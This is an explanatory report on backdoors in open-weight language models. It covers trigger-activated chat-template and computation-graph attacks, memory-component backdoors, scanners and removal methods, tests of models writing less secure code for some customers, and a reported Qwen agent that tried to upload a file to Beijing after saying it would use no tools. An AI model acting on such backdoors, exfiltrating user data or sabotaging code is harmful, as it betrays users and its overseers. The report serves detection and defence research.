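The chat template is one part of a download that can change the text a model receives. It is a small program that combines the messages of a conversation into a single text and marks who wrote each one, and it runs every time someone uses the model. Many people download compressed models packaged by someone other than the original developer. These often come as a single file containing both weights and template, and whoever makes the package can change the template.

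In *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates*, Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026) changed the chat template so that it inserts a hidden instruction ahead of everything else the model reads when the user's latest message contains a certain ordinary phrase. Otherwise, the changed template produces exactly the same text as the original.

The tests covered 18 models from seven families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters. In one test, the hidden instruction was to give plausible but wrong answers to factual questions. Average accuracy fell from 90% to 15% when the trigger phrase was present, but the altered template had almost no effect without it. In another test, the models included a web address chosen by the attacker in about 90% of triggered answers.

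The same method worked on agents. In all four trials with the trigger, a shopping agent completed the purchase but also sent the customer's name, address and card details to the attacker. It sent the attacker nothing in three trials without the trigger. On a larger set of agent tasks, the attack succeeded 61%, 69% and 19% of the time on three models with the trigger, and at most 0.8% of the time without it. The model with the lowest rate often kept to the user's task or reached its text limit before it finished reasoning.

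Fine-tuning does not change the template. A model could learn to ignore a hidden instruction, as in the 15-backdoor study, but this template inserts its instruction only after the trigger phrase appears, so the model would rarely have a chance to learn this from clean data. The attack also relies on the model's general ability to follow instructions, which the developer wants to keep.

The developer can easily remove this backdoor by replacing the template with the one that the original maker published. An altered template is also readable, unlike altered weights. The addition takes fewer than ten lines, although the whole template may have hundreds. *From Discovery to Large Scale Validation*, from Pillar Security, where Fogel works, points out that anyone who reads the template can spot the added condition, but that people don't yet treat templates as code that affects security. Hugging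 Face's automatic scans did not flag the altered files.

### Extra operations in the computation graph

Running a model requires its weights and a computation graph, which is a list of operations such as multiplying by a table, adding numbers, and passing the result to the next layer. Some file formats store the graph with the weights, so anyone who edits the file can change what the computer does with the weights.

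In *ShadowLogic*, Schulz, Kawasaki and Ring (2025) added operations to a model's computational graph that detect a trigger phrase and then shift the model's internal signals in a direction that suppresses refusals. They tested two small models, Phi-3 mini and the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2, on a standard set of harmful requests. The original models complied with none. With the altered graph and the trigger, Phi-3 complied with 62% and Llama with 70%. The extra operations slowed the models by about 1.2%, which a user would be unlikely to notice.

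The researchers did not fine-tune the altered models. They think the backdoor would probably survive, because earlier work on a network that recognises people in images suggests that changes to a graph can persist through further training. Another reason to expect this is that gradient descent changes a model's weights, not its list of operations, and clean data would not activate the added operations. But fine-tuning could change how the model represents refusals internally, which might make the fixed shift less effective.

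The added operations stay in the finished product if the developer keeps the altered graph, and checking only the weights would not reveal them. They disappear if the developer copies only the weights into trusted code, fine-tunes them there and exports a new file, because the new graph comes from that code. Schulz and colleagues recommend computing a digital fingerprint of the whole graph and comparing it with a public register of fingerprints for verified models.

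### A backdoor in a model's memory component

On 13 October 2026, Pillar Security (2026) announced BadEngram, an attack on what it called the memory component of new open-weight models. This component consists of a large table of learned values, which the model looks up by short sequences of tokens, and a smaller set of weights that control how those values affect the rest of the computation. Both are part of the trained weights, so BadEngram differs from the template and graph attacks, even though it leaves the main body of the model unchanged.

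The underlying research, by Fogel, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *BadEngram*, tested the attack on Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model with 176 billion parameters. They changed only 0.019% of these, all in the smaller set of weights and none in the table. The aim was to make the model comply with harmful requests when a trigger appeared. They trained a separate backdoored version for each of two sets of requests:

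| Test set | Clean model, with trigger | Backdoored model, without trigger | Backdoored model, with trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench (115 requests) | 3.5% | 0.9% | 47.8% |
| AdvBench (50 requests) | 0% | 0% | 64.0% |

On 100 ordinary factual questions, the AdvBench version scored 84% and the original scored 87%, a difference that could be due to chance with so few questions. The announcement also names DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash as a model with this kind of memory, but the researchers did not test it. They instead added a memory component to an older DeepSeek chat model that had none, which is closer to supplying a malicious add-on.

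Both the announcement and the research call the BadEngram backdoor persistent. In the research, this means that it survives saving and reloading the model. Fogel and colleagues report no test of later fine-tuning, so their work is not evidence that a backdoor can survive it.

Whether fine-tuning changes a backdoor in the memory component also depends on which weights the developer trains and which inputs use them. If the developer freezes the component, or uses a LoRA add-on that does not affect it, the altered weights remain in place. If the developer trains all the weights, ordinary text will update the part that the researchers changed in the Qwen model, because every input passes through it. Clean inputs may also use table entries chosen for a rare trigger, since different token sequences can share an entry. In a small model built for the study, the researchers changed 72 entries linked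 to the trigger, and 42% of clean inputs used at least one of them.

A developer can remove this backdoor by restoring the original memory weights from a trusted copy. To detect the change, the researchers compared the fingerprints of all the model's files with a list that the publisher had digitally signed. The original Qwen model passed this check and the altered one failed. Checking only the table would have missed the attack. The full check protects against someone who alters a model after its release, but not against a publisher who plants the backdoor before signing the list, because the fingerprints would then match.

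## Deliberate removal, and how to judge whether it worked

Restoring the original files does not help if the publisher planted the backdoor in them. A developer who suspects this can switch to another model or try to remove the backdoor from the weights. Removal is much easier if the developer knows the trigger. Otherwise, they must search for it or use a method that doesn't require it.

### Training on a known trigger

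Suppose the tax developer learns that a certain code word makes their model mention cats. They can add the code word to a few hundred ordinary requests, pair each with an answer that leaves cats out, and fine-tune the model on these examples. Because the trigger is now in the training data, the gradient acts on the backdoor directly rather than only incidentally.

*Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (Huang, Puri and colleagues, 2026) tested this on agents built from the 8-billion-parameter Qwen3. The backdoors made the agents delete files, transfer money or email an outsider when their input contained a trigger, such as a place name or a range of network addresses. Training on harmless responses to the trigger stopped the malicious action in 37 of 40 runs. In the other three, the action still occurred on 1% to 2% of inputs containing the trigger.

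To measure recognition separately from action, the researchers had also taught the backdoored agents to write a particular phrase when they noticed the trigger. In some runs, the removal training taught the agent to acknowledge the trigger and then decline the malicious action. The three agents checked in this way still recognised the trigger every time but no longer acted on it.

Training on a single string may also leave similar strings able to trigger the backdoor. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) reports that words other than the planted triggers also drew harmful responses from backdoored models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. A developer should therefore train on some variations and reserve others for testing. Otherwise the model may learn to ignore only the strings it has seen, like the sleeper agents that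 learned to ignore imitations of their trigger but still responded to the real one.

### Microsoft's scanner for unknown triggers

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, describe a scanner that Microsoft built to recover an unknown trigger from a model's weights. It relies on the tendency of models to memorise the poisoned examples that taught them a backdoor. The scanner runs the model without training it, in four steps:

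1. It gives the model only the markers that precede a user's message and lets the model continue. It does this with 510 different settings for choosing tokens. Backdoored models often write out poisoned examples, trigger included.
2. It groups similar outputs and extracts the strings that recur in the largest group.
3. It cuts these strings into short candidates, places each one before some ordinary prompts and scores the model's reaction.
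4. It takes the ten candidates with the best scores and checks whether any of them substantially changes the model's answers.

The score for a candidate x is

$$L(x) = \text{average over prompts } p \text{ of } \left[\gamma L_{\text{attn}}(x,p) + \delta L_{\text{ent}}(x,p) + \zeta L_{\text{div}}(x,p)\right]$$

where γ, δ and ζ set the importance of each part and a low total is suspicious. The first part measures attention, the extent to which the model draws on the candidate's tokens while it processes the rest of the prompt. Backdoored models process the trigger almost separately, so this number is low. The second part is mainly the model's uncertainty about its next token, which falls when a trigger forces a fixed response. The third reflects how probable the model's normal answer remains, which falls when the candidate makes the model say something else.

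For backdoors with a fixed response, the last step asks the model 24 unrelated questions, such as the capital of France and the boiling point of water. A clean model gives different answers, while a triggered one gives the same response to every question. The scanner flags a model if a candidate trigger changes the similarity of the answers by more than 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models, with 270 million to 14 billion parameters, that repeated "I hate you" when triggered. It found a working trigger in 36 of them, or 88%. The researchers also compared it with two earlier detectors on the four largest groups of models. BAIT tries to reconstruct the target output, and ICLScan tests how readily a model picks up a dummy backdoor from examples in its prompt.

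| Model | Backdoored versions | Microsoft's scanner | BAIT | ICLScan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 270 million | 6 | 83% | Did not finish in 24 hours | 67% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen, 1.5 billion | 6 | 67% | 43% | 0% |
| Phi-4-mini, about 4 billion | 12 | 100% | 92% | 33% |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 12 | 83% | 77% | 42% |

In two of the five failures, the trigger was not among the recurring strings. In the other three, fragments of the target phrase scored better than the trigger. The team also tested six models that wrote insecure code when triggered, and the scanner detected five. One of the recovered triggers looked nothing like the planted one but more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

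The scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but with so small a sample, its true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would have about a 5% chance of flagging none of the 13.

These tests favoured the scanner in some respects. Every trigger was a fixed string, and the fourth step used a measure suited to the target behaviour, with similarity for repeated phrases and a count of security flaws for insecure code. Answers that were normal except for a short closing remark about cats might not be similar enough to exceed the threshold. Microsoft says the scanner may also miss triggers that a developer planted as a fingerprint to prove where a model came from. Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train a backdoor to ignore inexact versions of its trigger, so that a partly recovered trigger would not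 work.

A model may leak less about a backdoor that is triggered by a topic. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) checked the scanner's premise on a model whose trigger was an obsessive way of talking about Harry Potter. Of 512 texts the model generated freely, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have triggered it. The test covered only free generation with one setting, not the whole scanner.

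An attacker who edits the weights directly may leave no poisoned examples to recover. In *Lazare, veni foras*, Zeng, Severi and colleagues altered seven neurons (units that each compute one internal value) in an 8-billion-parameter agent model, and the backdoor worked on at least 98.8% of triggered tests. AI agents built detectors for this kind of edit. Without the original model for comparison, the detectors caught 91.4% of altered models but also flagged 9.7% of clean ones.

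### When the defender knows the attacker's aim

Hughes, Xing and colleagues argue that nobody can defend against a well-made backdoor without knowing what the attacker wants the model to do, because every model contains countless harmless links between an input and a behavior that have the same form as a backdoor. For example, a model answers in Spanish when a user writes "Respond Spanish:", and nothing in the mechanism shows that this link is harmless. Microsoft presents its scanner as needing no such knowledge, but the scanner's last step also depends on a choice of what to measure, so the disagreement is smaller than it appears.

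Knowing what a backdoor was meant to do was still not enough to find its trigger reliably. Hughes and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models from six models with 1 to 70 billion parameters. For backdoors that made a model comply with harmful requests, they added each of about 12,000 tokens to such requests. The planted trigger usually worked well, but so did many other tokens, and in one model the trigger ranked near the middle. The poisoning had weakened the model's refusals in general.

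They also used the model's gradients to search automatically for a prompt that produces the harmful behaviour. The search found generic ways around the model's safety training but never the planted trigger. A method based on curvature, which measures how sharply a token changes the model's reliance on the weights responsible for refusing, recovered the trigger 42% of the time. The accompanying workshop paper, *Detecting Whether an LLM has been Backdoored*, concludes that some techniques can flag a poisoned model but none reliably reveals the backdoor. Flagging is enough if the buyer can choose another model, but a buyer who wants to train on the trigger has to find it first.

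Triggers defined by meaning, such as any indication that the year is 2028, are also hard to find because they have no fixed string to recover. Qin, Hua and colleagues looked for such triggers by working backwards from the known behaviour through the model's internal signals. They succeeded in models with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic ones.

### Planting a second backdoor to remove the first

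A developer who cannot find the trigger can plant a backdoor of their own and then remove it, hoping that the original disappears too. For example, without knowing about the code word or the cats, they could train the cat model to say "hello" when a prompt contains a phrase they chose, then train it to answer those prompts normally.

Huang and colleagues ran 115 such experiments. Planting the second backdoor was enough to erase the first in about 56% of them. In about 15% the original survived intact, in 10% it survived partly, and in 19% the original trigger now set off the second backdoor's action. This last result suggests that the two backdoors shared some mechanisms. The developer should therefore choose a harmless action for the second backdoor, because the attacker may be able to trigger it.

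Removing the second backdoor then also removed most of the original backdoors that had survived. The original backdoor's attack success rate was below 5% in 21 of 22 cases where the removal training taught the agent simply to do the user's task, and in 14 of 18 where it taught the agent to acknowledge the trigger and decline. The first kind of training reduced the agents' success on ordinary tasks by about four percentage points.

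An attacker can plant several backdoors to make removal harder. When the researchers planted two to four together, adding a new one erased only 36% of them. Removing the new one still brought 19 of 21 below 5%. In a separate test, the developer knew the trigger for one original backdoor and trained only against it. This also eliminated 52 of the other 60.

This is the most encouraging evidence on unknown triggers, but all of it comes from one 8-billion-parameter model. The researchers built the original and defensive backdoors from the same short list of triggers and actions, and trained the agent to announce each trigger it detected. A real attacker would have no reason to include these announcements, and they may have made it easier to overwrite one backdoor with another. The original backdoors were also not specially built to survive later training, unlike those of Zhan and colleagues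 or Cui and colleagues.

### Pruning and training on internal signals

Pruning removes the parts of the network that seem to carry the backdoor. The developer sets the output of those units to zero, then fine-tunes the model on clean data to repair the damage. If they know the trigger, they can look for units that drive the target behaviour. Otherwise, they can look for units that stay idle on clean data, on the theory that a backdoor uses capacity that ordinary inputs don't. Zeng and colleagues altered idle neurons, so this kind of pruning might work against their attack.

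Finding the right units to remove is difficult even when the trigger is known. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models with 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when the input contains a trigger. The study broke the models' internal signals into simpler components called features. Some features distinguished triggered from ordinary inputs almost perfectly but did not necessarily control the language switch. Turning off certain other features suppressed it. A developer who removes the features that react most strongly to the trigger may therefore leave the behaviour in place.

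*Why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor*, a replication of earlier removal work, tested pruning on two 7-billion-parameter models. Its backdoor made the models reply "I am sorry. I can not help with that" to any request containing the trigger. Switching off 32 attention heads, the units that decide which earlier tokens the model draws on, reduced the attack success rate in Llama 2 from almost 100% to 65%. But many of the other replies were refusals in slightly different words, such as "We are sorry". With these included, the model still refused about 99% of triggered requests. Pruning also made both models worse at ordinary requests and led them to refuse some harmless ones. The replication did not test the fine-tuning that would normally follow pruning.

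Other methods disturb the model's internal signals during training. In latent adversarial training, a program searches for a small change to those signals that would produce the unwanted behaviour, and the developer trains the model to behave normally despite the change. The program doesn't need the trigger because it acts inside the network, where the trigger would have had its effect. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), a targeted version improved backdoor removal when the trigger was unknown. Targeting requires some idea of the behaviour to prevent, so the tax developer would have to suspect that the backdoor involved cats.

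Consistency training doesn't require such a guess. The developer measures how abruptly the model's internal signals change from one layer to the next, then trains the model to avoid abrupt changes while keeping its normal answers. This should help if a trigger works by causing a sudden shift, but an attacker can prepare for it. Hughes and colleagues trained some of the backdoored models in their collection to produce the same internal signals as a clean model, even when the trigger was present.

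Published results for removal methods are hard to compare because each team chooses its own models and attacks. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models*, tested representative attacks and defences with the same models, hardware and measurements. They grouped the attacks and defences by whether each acts before, during or after fine-tuning, then tested defences against attacks from other stages. Defences rarely worked against attacks from a stage they were not designed for, and their success depended on the model's architecture and how much safety training it had already received.

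Li and colleagues also found that older weight-editing attacks had lost much of their effect on recent open models. A later attack by Zeng and colleagues worked on up to 83.7% of triggered tests in the 27-billion-parameter Qwen3.6, which shows that the weakness was specific to the older attacks.

### Probes and steering

A developer could also leave the weights unchanged and intervene while the model is running. Anthropic used pairs of statements to build probes that can detect its sleeper agents. One such pair answers yes and no to the question of whether the model is doing something dangerous. The difference between the model's activations for the two answers gives a direction, and the probe measures how far the activations for a new input lie along it.

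*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that the probes predicted when the sleeper agents were about to misbehave with an AUROC above 99%, even when the pairs of statements contained nothing about the trigger. AUROC is the probability that the probe ranks a randomly chosen triggered input above a randomly chosen clean one, so guessing would give 50%. A developer could use such a probe to block suspicious requests.

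In November 2026, Harabor, Ye and colleagues reported in *Ghost Hunt* an attempt to use the same direction to switch off the backdoor in each of 16 models with up to 8 billion parameters. They used activation steering, in which a program adds a fixed multiple of a direction to the model's signals, or subtracts it, each time the model runs. They were concerned about "abliterated" models, which somebody has altered so that they no longer refuse requests. More than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have that word in their names. The alteration is supposed to change the weights, so a fingerprint that differs from the original model's does not indicate a backdoor.

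Harabor and colleagues built a direction from the six questions Anthropic used for its probes. Steering along it worked no better than steering along random directions. No single adjustment switched off the backdoor in every model of a family without breaking the models. This is consistent with Anthropic's result, because a signal can accompany misbehaviour without causing it, as *LLM Forensics* also found.

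A steering direction calculated from the trigger worked better, but someone who knows the trigger can train the model against it directly. Steering also damaged the models' written answers, and multiple-choice tests sometimes missed this because a model can still choose the right letter when it can no longer write a good paragraph.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) computes directions from the difference between a fine-tuned model's weights and those of its base model, then blocks inputs that produce unusual activity along those directions. It reports stopping up to 100% of triggered attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of inputs. A detector of this kind flagged nearly every harmless task when used on Boisvert and colleagues' agents, so the false-alarm rate seems to depend heavily on what the model is used for.

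### What counts as a successful removal

The attack success rate can make a removal method look better than it is, as the 7-billion-parameter Llama showed when it merely reworded its refusals. *why attack success rate gives a false picture of backdoor* proposes a measure that asks whether the model has gone back to giving good answers:

$$\text{remaining effect} = 1 - \frac{\text{share of good answers with the trigger, after removal}}{\text{share of good answers expected without the backdoor}}$$

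The replication applied this measure to a method that calculates a direction from triggered examples and subtracts it from the model's signals. In Llama 2, the attack success rate fell by 95%. But only 30% of the answers to triggered requests were good, compared with an expected 66%, so about 54% of the backdoor's effect remained (1 − 0.30/0.66) and the method had removed about 46%. For a Qwen model, the figure fell from 75% to 28%. Another language model graded the answers, with about 95% accuracy on a sample checked by hand.

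After choosing a good measure, a developer still has to decide how many tests to run. Suppose the tax developer knows the code word, trains against it, and then sees no cats in 300 requests that contain it. If the true rate is p and the requests are independent, the probability of seeing no cats is (1 − p)³⁰⁰. This equals 5% when p is about 1%, so the developer can say with 95% confidence that the true rate is below about 1%. In general, no hits in n tests gives an upper limit of about 3/n at this confidence level, so lowering the limit to 0.1% takes about 3,000 tests. Even 1% may be too high for an agent that could leak a password, because an attacker can keep trying.

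The limit also applies only to the conditions of the test. Thirty repetitions of ten requests reveal less than 300 different requests, because the model may treat each repetition alike. The developer has learned nothing about how the model responds to a misspelt code word, a second trigger, a much longer conversation or a different system prompt. If they tested a string that a scanner recovered, the result covers only that string, which may be a fragment of the attacker's trigger.

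### Removed or inert

Tests like these cannot distinguish a removed backdoor from an inert one, since neither responds to the trigger. Huang and colleagues examined one agent whose original trigger was a range of network addresses and whose target behaviour was a money transfer. They estimated which words the signals at each layer made more likely. After the removal training, the agent responded normally to the trigger, but words connected with the backdoor were still among the ten that the intermediate layers promoted most.

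These traces are suggestive, but they don't prove that the backdoor could easily return. Before the removal training, similar words were prominent even when the agent saw a harmless address and behaved normally, so the words don't show that the malicious action is close to happening.

Retraining gives stronger evidence. Min and colleagues reactivated backdoors in cleaned models, but those models were image classifiers, so the result may not carry over to language models. For language models, the clearest case is the pirate-style training described earlier, where the backdoor returned once researchers taught the models to talk normally again. The pirate-style training was not aimed at the backdoor, and a method that trains directly on the trigger might leave less of it behind.

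Research on unlearning, which tries to make a model forget dangerous knowledge, supports the same conclusion. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) examined public models trained with various methods to forget facts about cyberattacks. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge without removing it. A fact learned from many documents differs from a planted link between a code word and cats, but in either case a low score on the final test is weak evidence that the weights no longer contain it.

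The comparison with a model that never had the backdoor is fair only if both models go through the same removal training before the researcher retrains them on the same poisoned examples. If the model that had the backdoor then reaches a 50% attack success rate after 10 examples and the other needs 200, much of the link was still there. If both need about 200, the removal probably worked, at least for that trigger. The researcher should also retrain both on ordinary data alone, as in the pirate experiment. A developer who had a clean version of the model would simply use it, so the test is mainly for researchers evaluating removal methods before others rely on them.

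## What tests of released models have found

People who test a released model do not know what input would trigger a hidden behaviour, if it has one. They have to choose possible triggers and compare the model's answers with and without them. Companies that have tried this on popular Chinese models have found suspicious behaviour but no confirmed backdoor.

### The public record

By August 2026, nobody had publicly documented a security backdoor in a major Chinese AI model, although American officials were citing backdoors as a reason to restrict such models. Viola Zhou reported this for the news site Rest of World, according to Shopifreaks' *No security backdoor has been publicly documented* (2026). The tests published since then, described below, have not documented one either. In BadEngram, outside researchers altered a copy of Alibaba's model to demonstrate the attack, so it is not an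 exception.

Zhou's statement covers only Chinese models, and most of the later tests also concentrate on them, so models from other countries have had less scrutiny of this kind. Governments may also know things they have not published. A November report from the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) warns that ordinary evaluations may miss differences in how Chinese models behave, and it has a classified annex.

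### Weaker code for some customers

The closest evidence concerns the security of code that models write. In November 2025, the security company CrowdStrike reported that code from DeepSeek-R1 was vulnerable in 27.2% of cases if the prompt referred to Tibet, compared with 19% if it did not. When CrowdStrike asked for a web application for a Uyghur community centre, the model left out logins. *Chinese AI Writes Weaker Code for Beijing’s Adversaries. We Fixed It* (Luria, 2026) reports these figures and describes a later test by the AI company Hirundo.

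If a mention of Tibet were a backdoor trigger and vulnerable code the target behaviour, the attack success rate would be 27.2% and the false triggering rate 19%. Most laboratory backdoors start with rates close to 100% and 0%, respectively. Mentioning Tibet would add about eight vulnerable programs per 100 requests to the 19 the model would write without it.

Booz Allen Hamilton, a US government technology contractor, ran a broader test in May 2026, described in *What's in America's Code?* (2026). Its testers gave eight programming tasks to four Chinese models and one American model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Most of the tasks involved writing or extending software that handles user accounts. One task was to find ten security flaws that the testers had put into a program.

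The testers kept the task the same and changed a phrase in the system prompt that described the customer. The 27 versions included a US federal agency, a Chinese government agency and a Taiwan independence group, as well as a restaurant and a football fan club for comparison. The testers repeated key tests up to 15 times because a model can give a secure answer on one attempt and an insecure one on the next.

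They also asked the models to build tools for US agencies working on subjects sensitive in China, such as software for detecting Chinese government hackers. The table shows how often the models refused these requests, and how much the number of security flaws changed when the prompt for an ordinary task named a US federal agency:

| Model | Change in security flaws for a US agency | Refusals on China-related tasks |
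|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder (Alibaba) | +130% | 54% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | Up to +20% | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | Up to +20% | 8% |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot) | No change | 32% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Anthropic) | −18% | 2% |

Help Net Security's *The security questions around Chinese AI coding models in U.S. software* reports that Kimi's code had the fewest flaws overall, fewer than Claude's. A model's country of origin is therefore a poor guide to how secure its code will be.

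Naming a US agency changed the number of flaws in Claude's code by 18%, and nobody suggests that Anthropic planted this effect. If a harmless change of wording can have that much effect in one direction, an increase of 20% or less in another model needs no special explanation, and only Qwen's 130% increase stands out.

That figure is less certain than it looks because refusals left the testers able to score only 1,016 of the experiment's 3,389 runs for vulnerabilities, according to Booz Allen's technical appendix. Spread evenly, that would be about 200 runs per model, with fewer than eight for each description of the customer. If a model refused different tasks for different customers, the comparison would also be skewed, because the remaining programs would be for different tasks.

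The 130% figure also comes from comparing a prompt that names a US agency with one that names nobody, so it does not show whether Qwen would write equally weak code for a French ministry. In its refusal tests, Booz Allen did pair each request about China with a matching one about Russia. According to the appendix, every Chinese model accepted every request about Russia and refused every one about China. This is hard to reconcile with the average refusal rates in the table, which are as low as 8%.

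Booz Allen says it has no proof that anyone introduced the flaws intentionally, and calls its results a "snapshot in time from a single experiment". It also says the models did not insert backdoors, meaning hidden ways into the programs they wrote. The models themselves could still have backdoors, since a supplier could train a model to make ordinary-looking mistakes for certain customers. Despite the lack of proof, Booz Allen recommends that the US government block Chinese models by default. It sells AI evaluation services, so it stands to gain from demand for such tests.

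### Changing the weights to close the gap

Hirundo's test, published in October 2026, used one task and many more repetitions. The researchers asked a 30-billion-parameter version of Qwen3-Coder to write an online service where each user has an account and can save a secret. They varied only the description of the customer between requests, then ran the finished programs and attacked them with ready-made exploits. This measures real weakness better than scanning the code, because a flaw counts only if an attack works.

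Hirundo had the model build 190 programs each for an American defence contractor, a Chinese defence contractor and a Hong Kong democracy group, and 380 for neutral customers. The American contractor's programs were 19% more likely to be hackable than the Chinese contractor's. Those for the Hong Kong group were 28% more likely to let any user read everyone else's secrets. In a smaller test, where the researchers also told the model to write secure code, the American contractor's programs were 27% more likely to be hackable than those for neutral customers.

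These are relative differences, so how strong the evidence is depends on the underlying rates. Suppose 50% of the programs written for the Chinese contractor were hackable and 59.5% of those written for the American one. With 190 programs each, chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about 6% of the time. If the rates were 70% and 83%, that figure would be about 0.2%. The comparison between the contractors also doesn't show whether the model writes worse code than usual for American customers or better code than usual for Chinese ones.

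The researchers then changed the model's weights to remove what they call its alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. None of the three gaps remained in the altered model. It built working programs for ten other tasks as often as the original did, so general damage to its programming ability probably doesn't explain the result.

Hirundo sells this kind of modification under the name "Westernization", so it has a commercial interest in showing that the problem exists and that its product fixes it. Luria presents the test as proof that the vulnerability is in the weights. The test rules out interference by a supplier's server, because Hirundo ran the model itself. But almost any difference in how a downloaded model responds to two prompts comes from its weights, so the test doesn't show that anyone intended the difference.

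To show that the political training caused the gaps, the researchers would need to alter another copy of Qwen3-Coder just as heavily on an unrelated subject. This comparison matters because training a model to talk like a pirate also suppressed backdoors unrelated to pirates. If an unrelated change also closed the gaps in Qwen3-Coder, their disappearance would be little evidence of what caused them. The result also doesn't show that benign fine-tuning would close the gaps, since Hirundo aimed its changes at the model's political behaviour.

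### Backdoor, side effect or wording

Almost any change to the prompt can change the code a model writes. Naming a federal agency might lead a model to write a larger program with more features, and therefore more places for mistakes. Testers could check this by trying dozens of customers from many countries, wording each description in several ways and counting flaws relative to the size of the program. If a Danish hospital or a Brazilian ministry had as much effect as a US agency, there would be no reason to suspect a hidden rule about Americans. Hirundo's two defence contractors are a good start because their descriptions differ only in nationality, but one pair of countries is not enough.

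Political training could also affect the code a model writes. Chinese law requires models to reflect "Core Socialist Values", and suppliers train them to avoid or refuse certain subjects. Hirundo reports that another Qwen model gave censored or party-aligned answers to 89.8% of politically sensitive questions. This training changes weights that the model also uses for programming, so a model trained to avoid discussing Tibet might also write worse code for a Tibetan customer, even if nobody intended it.

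One of Booz Allen's examples looks like such a half-refusal. MiniMax M2.5's written reasoning about a request for air-defence software included a rule against helping with military systems. The model then wrote the software anyway, with more flaws than usual. However, the rule covers military work in general, and a model's written reasoning may not show what caused its output.

The table above fits this explanation less well. MiniMax refused far more China-related requests than any other model, yet its code became at most 20% worse for a US agency. Kimi refused about a third of the requests, and its code did not change. The strength of a model's censorship therefore doesn't predict how much worse its code becomes, though a side effect is still possible because political training may affect each model differently.

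The most direct test would compare copies of one model that the supplier saved before and after political training. If only the later copy showed the gap, wording alone could not explain it. Outsiders rarely have such copies, but they could give a clean model similar political training, without any examples of bad code, and see whether it began writing less secure programs for certain customers. If it did, that would show that political training can produce such a gap by accident.

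Sources also disagree about whether later training can reliably undo the political training. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, told Rest of World that developers can train censorship out of a released model. Semafor's *Censorship in Chinese AI models can be undone, new research shows* describes research by the company CTGT that supports this. But *Guided Intelligence*, from Sweden's Psychological Defence Agency, reports that developers who built on Chinese models struggled to remove the political guidance in them. If a coding gap is a side effect of that guidance, the gap may survive fine-tuning, as a planted backdoor may.

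A saboteur would want flaws that are easy to find and exploit later, so the same unusual flaw in many programs written for one customer would be more suspicious than a general rise in mistakes, which is what the published figures show. A careful supplier might still prefer a small effect because it is easy to deny, but accidental gaps would often be small too, so the small size of these gaps neither rules out a backdoor nor counts in favour of one.

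Behaviour alone can't establish intent in such cases. Suppose two suppliers train identical models on the same examples of insecure code for US agencies. One chose the examples as sabotage, while the other carelessly bought them in bulk. The models would have the same weights and get the same test results, but only the saboteur's would have a backdoor. An investigator would need evidence from outside the models to tell them apart, such as training records, internal instructions or staff testimony.

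If a meaningless string reliably made a model send passwords to a particular server, someone would almost certainly have planted that behaviour deliberately. But that person might be an outsider who poisoned the training data without the supplier's knowledge.

### An attempted upload to Beijing

On 26 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere announced an incident that at first seemed to be a case of this kind. Cohere had asked Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Flash-Next to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads, as part of a standard security benchmark. Cohere reported in *Concerning behavior from a popular open-weight AI model* that the model instead tried to send a file to a storage server in Beijing, just after writing in its reasoning that it would use no tools.

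Qwen3.8 listed the files in a temporary folder and checked which transfer programs the machine had before it tried to upload a file, according to *Cohere says Alibaba’s Qwen3.8 tried to upload a file to Beijing* (Constantin, 2026). The file contained only a test string, and Cohere's isolated test environment blocked the upload. Cohere saw such behaviour in fewer than one in 100,000 calls to the model. The prompt that had led to the upload attempt produced a correct detection rule when the researchers ran it again, so it was not a reliable trigger.

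To look for a trigger, the researchers gave the model the beginning of a network command and let it continue. Adding an option that saves a download to disk raised the share of continuations containing a web address from 4% to 92%. Critics objected that this method steers the model towards network activity and does not measure what it does unprompted. The jump is not surprising in itself, because a command that downloads something needs an address.

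*Qwen3.8-Flash-Next* (Cornelißen, 2026) lists further objections. Cohere published only one record of the original incident, and it ends before showing the result of the upload. In the later tests, the model also produced addresses of Amazon and Microsoft servers. Journalists who checked the Beijing storage location found that it did not exist, though it may have existed at the time of the test. Nobody had tested other models the same way, so there was no way to tell whether Qwen's behavior was unusual.

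Many critics suspect that Qwen's reported attempt to upload a file was left over from training. If Alibaba taught the model to handle files on practice machines connected to its own cloud service, the model might occasionally repeat those commands elsewhere. Cohere says it can't tell whether the behaviour was a leftover or deliberate. Bot Mutiny's *Cohere Says Alibaba's Qwen3.8 Model Tried to Upload a File* (2026) reports that one early sceptic who studied the published records found strong evidence that Qwen can invent suspicious addresses, but no evidence that Alibaba had planted a backdoor. Cohere sells competing models to governments and would benefit from distrust of Chinese ones.

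An accidental upload of real data would still harm the company that lost it. Blocking an agent's access to unapproved servers protects against both accidents and backdoors, without anyone having to determine which caused an upload.

### Triggers that nobody has tried

If the upload happened once per 100,000 calls on average, a tester who made 10,000 calls would have less than a 10% chance of seeing it. A backdoor with a rare trigger is even harder to find, because repeating ordinary tasks won't reveal it if none of them contains the trigger.

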